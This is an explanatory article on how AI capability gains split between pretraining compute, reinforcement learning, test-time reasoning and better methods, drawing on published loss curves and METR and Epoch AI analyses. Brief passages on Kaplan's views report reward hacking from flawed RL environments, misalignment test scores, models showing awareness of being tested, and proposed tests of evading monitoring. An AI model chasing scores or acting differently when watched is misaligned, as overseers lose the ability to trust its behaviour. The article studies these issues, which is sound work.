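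Defenders of GPT-4.5 also have to explain why, if a reasoning version would have been so good, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT that August without releasing one. Cost and speed are plausible reasons, but they are also disadvantages of scaling up. The strongest claim made for GPT-4.5 therefore remains untested.

GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working. Its results are consistent with the usual gain from about ten times the compute, though they are too uncertain to rule out a somewhat smaller gain. They are stronger evidence that, in early 2025, companies could get more useful improvement per dollar in other ways.

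### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system with two main models, one that answers most questions quickly and one that reasons for longer, and a router that chooses between them. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly double GPT-4.5's 38.0%, though OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a fixed subset of 477 tasks. On MMMU, GPT-5 scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 used much more test-time compute than GPT-4.5, which answered straight away, so the gains reflect that extra compute as well as the training.

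OpenAI hasn't said how much compute GPT-5 took, but Epoch AI argues that it took less than GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then developers found ways to use far more post-training compute productively, by training models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it was much cheaper. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million.

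Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would match the $202 million model. It warns that the tenfold figure is rough, comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. METR's results at least make a large reduction plausible. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's reasoning models up to the December 2024 preview of o3 were built on GPT-4o or its smaller version, with only 1% to 30% more compute. METR first estimated o3's time horizon at 94 minutes, about ten times GPT-4o's.

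This explains how a model with a smaller training run could beat GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and OpenAI would have had to test the new methods at that size before relying on them. It also needed more high-quality training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

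A much larger pretraining run was barely possible. Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. OpenAI needed many of those to serve users and run experiments.

This account is an outside inference and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run used less.

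### How the version number lost its link to scale

Chen said OpenAI chose the name GPT-4.5 because the model performed as well as the company had projected for that point in the sequence. Under the old pattern, an increase of one in the version number meant about 100 times the compute, and an increase of half meant about ten times. GPT-4.5 fits that pattern reasonably well, whether or not OpenAI originally hoped to call it GPT-5.

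GPT-5 doesn't fit the pattern of a hundredfold increase in training compute with each version. A hundred times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, it fell short of that by a factor of at least four or five, and probably ten or more. Yet its time horizon was 25 or 61 times GPT-4's, depending on the estimate, an improvement similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Someone who assumed that both improvements came with 100 times the compute would credit scale with a gain that came largely from reasoning training and longer thinking.

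## How much of the gain comes after pretraining?

Between early 2024 and late 2025, most of the improvement in OpenAI's models seems to have come after pretraining. In 2026, pretraining began to contribute much more again. The best evidence for both claims is the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026, after years of keeping such figures secret. These losses are measured on base models, before any post-training, so if two models have the same loss but very different test scores, the difference in scores probably comes from later training or longer reasoning.

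### The two published loss curves

Pachocki published OpenAI's curve on 22 November. It runs from GPT-3.5 through GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship, to a stronger, unreleased model. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with a curve for the Claude models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also compares the losses with AECI scores, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

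The tables give the main values reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of both curves by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's own post gives approximate losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
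| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss (Anthropic's scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
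| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company used its own test data and units. Claude's lower numbers therefore don't mean that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI tested on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and code is often easier to predict than prose.

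The choice of unit alone can make a large difference to the reported loss. If one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, a model with an average loss of 1.00 per token has a total loss of 250. If another tokenizer splits the same file into 200 tokens, an equally good model that uses it has the same total loss but an average of 1.25. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, suggested that companies might instead report bits per byte, which converts the total loss to bits and divides it by the file's length in bytes. Both models would then score 0.36. This would remove the effect of the tokenizer, but scores would still depend on the test text.

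The two curves have a similar shape. OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4 to o3, except for GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply in 2026. Anthropic's also fell faster in 2026. The drop from Fable 5.2 to the November internal model was nearly as large as the drop over the year from mid-2024 to mid-2025. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes its acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating the work.

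### Models with the same loss and very different scores

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI, and o3 22 points higher. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.10, as in the earlier worked example, a 22-point gain would take a model from 50% to 90%. The equal losses fit Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI built its first reasoning models on GPT-4o. If so, o1's lead must come from later training and the reasoning that this training taught it to do.

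GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a clearly lower loss than o3, but its AECI was 12 points lower. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, is a more informative comparison because OpenAI used similar post-training for both models and neither reasoned at length before answering. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining helped, but it helped less than reasoning training did and took far more compute.

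These scores come from a private index run by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models at their public settings but its own at their best internal settings, so comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable than comparisons across the two. METR's independent time-horizon measurements rank GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 in the same order.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their AECI rose by 10.5 points. Of that rise, 2.9 points came with 3.6 and 7.6 came with 3.7, Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.238 compared with 0.237) but scored 3.6 points lower. That gap is small enough that noise in the index might explain some of it.

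These figures can't be used to divide all later progress between pretraining and post-training, because the estimated gains add up to more than the actual gain. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the AECI rose by about 3.6 points for every 0.01 that the loss fell. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.143 lower than GPT-4o's, so at that rate, better pretraining alone would have added 51 points. Adding the 22 points that o3 gained with almost no change in loss would give Astra a score of 200, but its actual score was 176.4.

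One possible explanation is that each further 0.01 reduction in loss now brings a smaller gain in the AECI. Another is that OpenAI's loss on its own code has fallen faster than its loss on text in general. If we instead credit post-training with o3's 22 points and pretraining with everything since, pretraining accounts for 27 of the 49 points between GPT-4o and Astra, or a little over half. But this assumes that post-training contributed nothing new in the year and a half after o3, which is very unlikely. And if reinforcement learning works better on a better base model, part of the gain depends on both pretraining and post-training and can't be assigned to just one.

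### How reinforcement learning raises scores

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use approaches that work. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem in 1 attempt out of 20. After practising on many similar problems, it might succeed in 15 out of 20, raising its test score from 5% to 75%. Its published pretraining loss would not change, because the developer measured that loss before reinforcement learning began.

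Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning would not solve the problem, because this training rewards answers that work, whether or not they resemble what people usually write. A model could become much better at solving problems while becoming slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Reinforcement learning gives a model much less feedback than pretraining does. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its developer uses another 10% of that compute for reinforcement learning, at roughly 10 operations per parameter per token, the model can process about 600 billion tokens. That is enough for 60 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and in the simplest set-up each attempt receives one score. In pretraining, the model had 10 trillion correct tokens to learn from. So it is not surprising that reinforcement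 learning seems better at teaching a model to use its knowledge than at adding new knowledge.

Reinforcement learning has kept improving models over long training runs, at least for some developers. Microsoft (2026) reports "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of training steps for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on contest mathematics, difficult programming problems and SWE-bench Verified. This means that going from 100 steps to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The result is useful evidence that gains from reinforcement learning don't level off quickly, though it comes from one company testing its own model on benchmarks it chose.

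The early increases were cheap because developers started from so little, but the table shows how quickly that advantage disappears.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

If each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain in scores, the third increase adds 100 times as much compute as the first for about the same gain. This suggests that developers can't repeat the early gains many times without better methods.

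### How test-time compute raises scores

A model that answers a hard question immediately can use only a few tokens' worth of computation. Writing out its reasoning first lets it save intermediate results in the text, try a second approach and check its answer. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer and about 10¹⁶, or 100 times as much, for one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Pretraining the model would still take as much compute as 600 million of these longer answers.

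None of this affects the loss, because the loss test requires a probability for each next token straight away, with no room to reason.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares extra training to better intuition and extra test-time compute to slower, more methodical thought. He wrote that many people had become excited about OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they misread the charts. OpenAI's original charts showed o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest rising with training compute and test-time compute in separate panels. Both panels used a logarithmic compute axis, which hides how quickly the cost grows. Suppose a model scores 40% when it spends 10 cents per question, and gains 10 percentage points each time spending increases tenfold. Reaching 50% would cost $1 per question, 60% would cost $10 and 70% would cost $100. The developer or customer pays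 that price for every question, whereas the developer pays for training once.

There may also be a limit on how much reasoning a model can use productively. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at about the largest amount of compute they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it, a behaviour Tillman calls compute extrapolation. A model of the first kind that trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would gain nothing from a million. Tillman sets the limit at the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent, so that one unusually long training task doesn't distort it.

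Compute extrapolation can be partial. Tillman describes it with a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the point at which performance stops rising, and the slope compares progress beyond the training limit with what the earlier trend predicted. If a model scores 60% at the limit and had been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a slope of 1 would take it to 80% with 100 times the compute. A slope of 0.5 would take it to 70%, and a slope of 0 would leave it at 60%.

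Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some subjects. He expects it to work best in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check its progress. The evidence is indirect, since outsiders don't know how much compute developers used per task in training. But if he is right, the returns to test-time compute have improved, and a model's capability depends more than before on how much a tester spends.

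The timing of overall progress offers some support for the importance of reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. According to Epoch AI, this was roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers began to use more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time. But the match is rough, because OpenAI did not release o1 until September and the index includes developers whose losses are unpublished.

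### Is loss still the best guide to progress?

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, including ones nobody predicted, and later techniques as ways of drawing them out. OpenAI noticed that GPT-4 could already benefit from reasoning step by step, and then trained models to do it well. On this view, o1's success depended on an ability that pretraining had produced.

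Pachocki also argues that loss stays informative for longer than benchmarks, which soon become too easy for models. Developers can measure loss before they start reinforcement learning, so it is useful as an early warning. His most striking example is from mathematics, where OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year. The models began to produce groundbreaking results after the company switched to one with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

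In the mathematics example, a large improvement followed a fall in loss, but thezvi points out that this doesn't establish the cause, since everything else was improving over the same period. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He matched them afterwards, so his 0.68 to 0.70 forecast will be a better test if he can say beforehand what would count as failure.

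Even the size of the next step is hard to interpret, because nobody knows the floor. Cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Mint reports that Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He mainly disagrees with Pachocki's proposal that AI companies adopt shared limits based partly on loss and stay within them until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan's first objection is that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. In the passage Faisal quotes, Kaplan says loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper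 bound".

This objection is strong against using loss to measure what a finished model can do. It is weaker against Pachocki's claim about potential, because OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, which might well have beaten o3. The two men mostly disagree about which quantity matters. Scores after post-training are the right measure of how good a product is, but loss is also worth considering when judging what future post-training might achieve. A direct test would give several base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and test-time compute, but neither company has published one at this scale.

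Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse to stay within a limit. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and using test data in an unfamiliar format. These changes could raise the measured loss without making the finished model less capable, and the developer would sacrifice little because customers don't pay for a low loss. The same choices can also vary between generations for reasons unrelated to a limit, which is another reason not to read too much into small differences in loss.

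Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which its models practise. A mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning but add capability scores taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

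### Doubts about OpenAI's curve

The shape of OpenAI's curve might partly be a measurement artefact. Thezvi reports that Ord suspects this. Thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

A small test set is a bigger problem for the exact level of loss than for comparisons between models, because OpenAI scored every model on the same text. If that text is unusually easy, it is easy for all of them. The use of code as the test text is more worrying. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor measure of the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Free Press Journal. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, the loss on code could have fallen faster than the loss on other text. Newer models may also have an advantage because they learned from more recent code, which shares software libraries and coding habits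 with the test set.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, even though the curve looks flat. The tokenizer change could therefore affect our view of progress between 2023 and 2024, but not the comparison of GPT-4o with o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, which all came after the switch.

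Two other results suggest that the steep fall in 2026 is at least partly real. Suleyman said Microsoft's MAI-2 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model on the same test. Microsoft presumably didn't train on OpenAI's private code, so a model can reach a low loss on this test without having trained on that code. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also fell faster in 2026.

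METR's findings suggest that capability gains have accelerated less than the fall in pretraining loss. In an analysis of 24 November, reported by 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the ECI. In a separate investigation of Anthropic, described in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even the top of that range is below the bottom of the range for OpenAI's loss.

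Part of the mismatch may come from the starting point. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of 2023 to 2025, so even a moderate improvement looks like a huge acceleration. The ECI was already rising quickly in those years because of reasoning training, so a similar acceleration would have required much faster growth. Developers may also need time to learn how to get the most out of better base models. But the simplest reading is that a given fall in loss doesn't bring a fixed gain in capability, and forecasters who assume it does will probably overestimate how much the 2026 improvement in pretraining has added so far.

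The curves also don't show how OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their losses, because both companies plotted loss against time. Raschka wrote that he would like to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the lower losses came with larger training runs or mainly with better methods.

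## How much of the gain comes from compute and how much from better methods?

A new model has usually been trained with both more compute and better methods than its predecessor, so comparing the two models can't show how much each factor contributed. Studies that try to separate the factors find that both have mattered a great deal, but estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Separating them is difficult partly because some methods save more compute the larger the training run, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

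### How crediting compute alone misleads a forecaster

Researchers often combine compute and better methods into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If a new method lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

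| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Orders of magnitude gained in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1.20 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Effective compute | 1 | 12 | 144 | 2.16 |

Suppose also that a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. After two years, the score is 21.6 points higher. A forecaster who looks only at training compute, which grew by 1.20 orders of magnitude, concludes that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 18 points, which is 1.8 times the true figure.

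As long as compute and efficiency keep growing at their past rates, the forecasts stay accurate despite the mistake, but they go wrong when those rates change. If a developer trains a model with ten times the compute but the same methods, the forecaster expects a gain of 18 points, but the score rises by only 10. If compute growth slows to twofold a year while methods keep improving as before, the forecaster expects a gain of about 11 points over two years, but the score rises by almost 16.

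More releases don't help separate the effects of compute and efficiency if the two always rise in the same proportion. Crediting the whole gain to compute then fits the data as well as crediting it all to better methods. Researchers need cases in which one changes without the other, or at least in which the two change in different proportions.

### Estimates from many past models

One approach is to fix a level of performance and record how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from image recognition, where the compute needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

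The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each training token counts for more in later years. Models published in the same year varied a lot in size, so the fit could separate the effect of the year from the effect of size. It implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold per year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold).

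Gundlach and colleagues report that the 2024 study estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold from better methods over the whole period, or a little over four orders of magnitude. Training compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same years. By these figures, compute provided a little over 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and better methods provided the rest.

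But larger training runs also tended to use better methods, so some of the gain attributed to methods may have come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. Spread over 11 years, that would lower the average growth in efficiency only from about 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year.

These estimates cover pretraining loss up to 2023, so they exclude most of the later gains from reasoning training. The capability scores behind the ECI include those gains. In their 2025 paper on that method, Ho and colleagues say their estimates of efficiency growth are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. They also found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

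To turn that into a rate of efficiency growth, we need to know how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay fixed. This amount differs quite a lot between Meta's Llama generations, each made with one recipe. The table shows roughly how much this difference matters. It uses a total gain of 0.55 units a year and assumes that training compute grew fourfold a year.

| Series used to measure the effect of compute | Capability gained per tenfold increase | Growth in effective compute needed each year | Growth left for better methods each year |
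|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| Average of three Llama generations | 0.39 | 26-fold | 6-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 92-fold | 23-fold |

The estimate varies almost sixfold depending on which generation of Llama is used for comparison, and the uncertainty in the 0.55 figure widens the range further. The last column also includes the effects of everything other than training compute, including longer reasoning and any extra preparation for the tests. If the compute of the best models grew less than fourfold a year, as Epoch AI's figures for the period after GPT-4 suggest, even more of the gain must have come from these other factors.

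Estimates also depend on which older models they include. A company with weak methods can still train a frontier model by using a great deal of compute. When a more efficient company then matches that model, the drop in compute looks huge, even if the most efficient developers have barely improved. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are often mentioned as examples of inefficiently trained frontier models. An estimate that includes them measures how quickly the compute needed for a new capability falls after someone first reaches it, which can be much faster than progress among the most efficient developers.

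Efficiency seems to have grown at least twofold a year on average since 2012. The evidence for a much higher figure depends heavily on the choice of models.

### Testing the inventions one at a time

If methods became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to find the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them by training small transformers with and without some of the main changes of the past decade. These included newer activation functions (the simple formulas applied between a network's layers), ways of encoding each token's position in the text, and optimizers. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

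Most of the changes each saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from adopting the transformer, predicted a total gain of about 22-fold, but a model with all the changes was only about 8 times as efficient as the older design. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from other studies that further changes, such as better data selection and better tokenizers, added less than another factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore explain a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

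Gundlach and colleagues' main explanation was that one of the largest savings, from switching from LSTMs to transformers, grows with the size of the training run. An LSTM, the standard language model before transformers, is a neural network that reads a text one token at a time. They trained both types at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run. By contrast, later changes to the transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

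Switching from Kaplan's recommended model size to Chinchilla's also saves more compute at larger scale, because the two recommendations differ more as models grow.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 2023 compute levels and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The switch to transformers provided a 352-fold gain and the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other changes they included added less than threefold combined.

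On this account, the steady yearly growth in efficiency is partly an artifact of the baseline used to measure it. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer, developers would still have trained larger models each year, and each would have beaten an LSTM of equal compute by a wider margin. Methods would seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, even though they hadn't improved on the first transformer at all.

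The 352-fold figure is much less secure than the small-scale results. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, so the calculation extends the trend far beyond the tested range. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Chinchilla's, which is uncertain for many models. The study also covers changes only up to 2023, when reinforcement learning had contributed little. Still, it makes a strong case that a single number for "algorithmic progress per year" is misleading unless it comes with the scale and the older method used for comparison.

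### Why the credit can't always be divided

Some methods help more at larger scales, which creates a problem that better data wouldn't solve. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example based on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Developers adopt it when training runs use 10²² FLOP, where it makes training 1.1 times as efficient. They later scale up to 10²⁵ FLOP, where it makes training 4 times as efficient. The table shows how much compute the old design would need to match each model.

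| | Trained with 10²² FLOP | Trained with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| Mixture of experts | 1.1 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Going from the old design at the smaller scale to the new design at the larger one multiplies effective compute by 4,000. If the developer changed the design first, the design contributed a factor of 1.1 and the extra compute a factor of about 3,600. If the developer scaled up first, the extra compute contributed a factor of 1,000 and the design a factor of 4. Both calculations are correct, and they differ by a factor of about 3.6 because that part of the gain comes only from combining the new design with the larger scale.

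The distinction matters most for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. If much of the value of new methods appears only at larger scale, progress in methods would slow too. This is one argument against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI software research and progress speeds up sharply without much additional hardware. A forecast for fixed compute based on the 4-fold gain would be far too optimistic, since the gain at that scale was only 1.1-fold.

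Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the resulting error is small in practice, because AI companies probably compare each new model with methods from only a few months or a year earlier. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. The reported figure is too high, but not by nearly as much as in the mixture-of-experts example, because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements.

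This reply fits the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, who compared methods across more than a decade and a very large increase in compute. But it depends on Davidson's guess about how companies measure efficiency, and the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 is invented. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurement at fixed compute, which would settle the question.

### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

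In December 2026, Anthropic released an unusual piece of evidence for the importance of methods. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Some had taken much less. McCandlish concluded that compute is a poorer guide to the pace of frontier progress than people had expected and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. (机器之心 also attributes the compute figure to McCandlish, while ITHome credits it to Jared Kaplan.)

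This is surprising when compared with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute of leading models had grown fourfold a year from there, a frontier model in March 2026 would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A frontier Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would have used at most about a thirteenth of that, and less than five times as much as GPT-4. But it would be far more capable than GPT-4, so most of the improvement would have to come from better methods, better data and longer reasoning.

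The claim is hard to assess because Anthropic didn't name the models. It covers only "most" of them, and the exceptions could be the largest and most important models of the year. Companies also release small, cheap models alongside their flagships, so a claim about most releases is weak evidence about the flagships. The stronger part of the claim is that some of the models below the line were at the frontier when they came out, but a model can be at the frontier in one area, such as coding, without being the company's best overall.

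Claude Mythos, a 2026 model whose cybersecurity abilities alarmed many people, shows how much the missing names matter. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues from ECI scores that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. An outside calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos's training compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times McCandlish's line. It assumes that Anthropic used about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, or the equivalent, for three months at 40% of their top speed, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

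If this is right, Mythos was one of the exceptions, and a big increase in compute is an obvious explanation for at least part of the jump. If Mythos took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the jump must have come mainly from better methods. The calculation is based on hardware that a company of Anthropic's size could plausibly have used, so it shows only what was possible. Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is correct.

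Anthropic has some reason to emphasise its methods, since doing so makes its researchers look good. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that it can't see their data. But he also drew a conclusion that would bring Anthropic more regulation. Since June 2026, the company has recommended that rules for large AI developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

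### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A month earlier, METR had published an outside investigation of Anthropic that also pointed to methods. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw internal data on training compute, the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares progress since October 2025 with progress in the year and a half before.

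Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by AECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the speedup was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the speed-up, but it did not find that compute had stopped growing or stopped helping. In the worked example, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If progress then doubles in speed, effective compute grows 144-fold a year, as much as it previously grew in two years. With compute still growing fourfold, efficiency must now grow 36-fold. Compute contributes as much as before, but its share of the yearly gain, measured in orders of magnitude, falls from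 56% to 28%.

METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It guessed about 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), but called this very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant. The 80% concerns who or what produced the better methods, not how much those methods contributed compared with compute.

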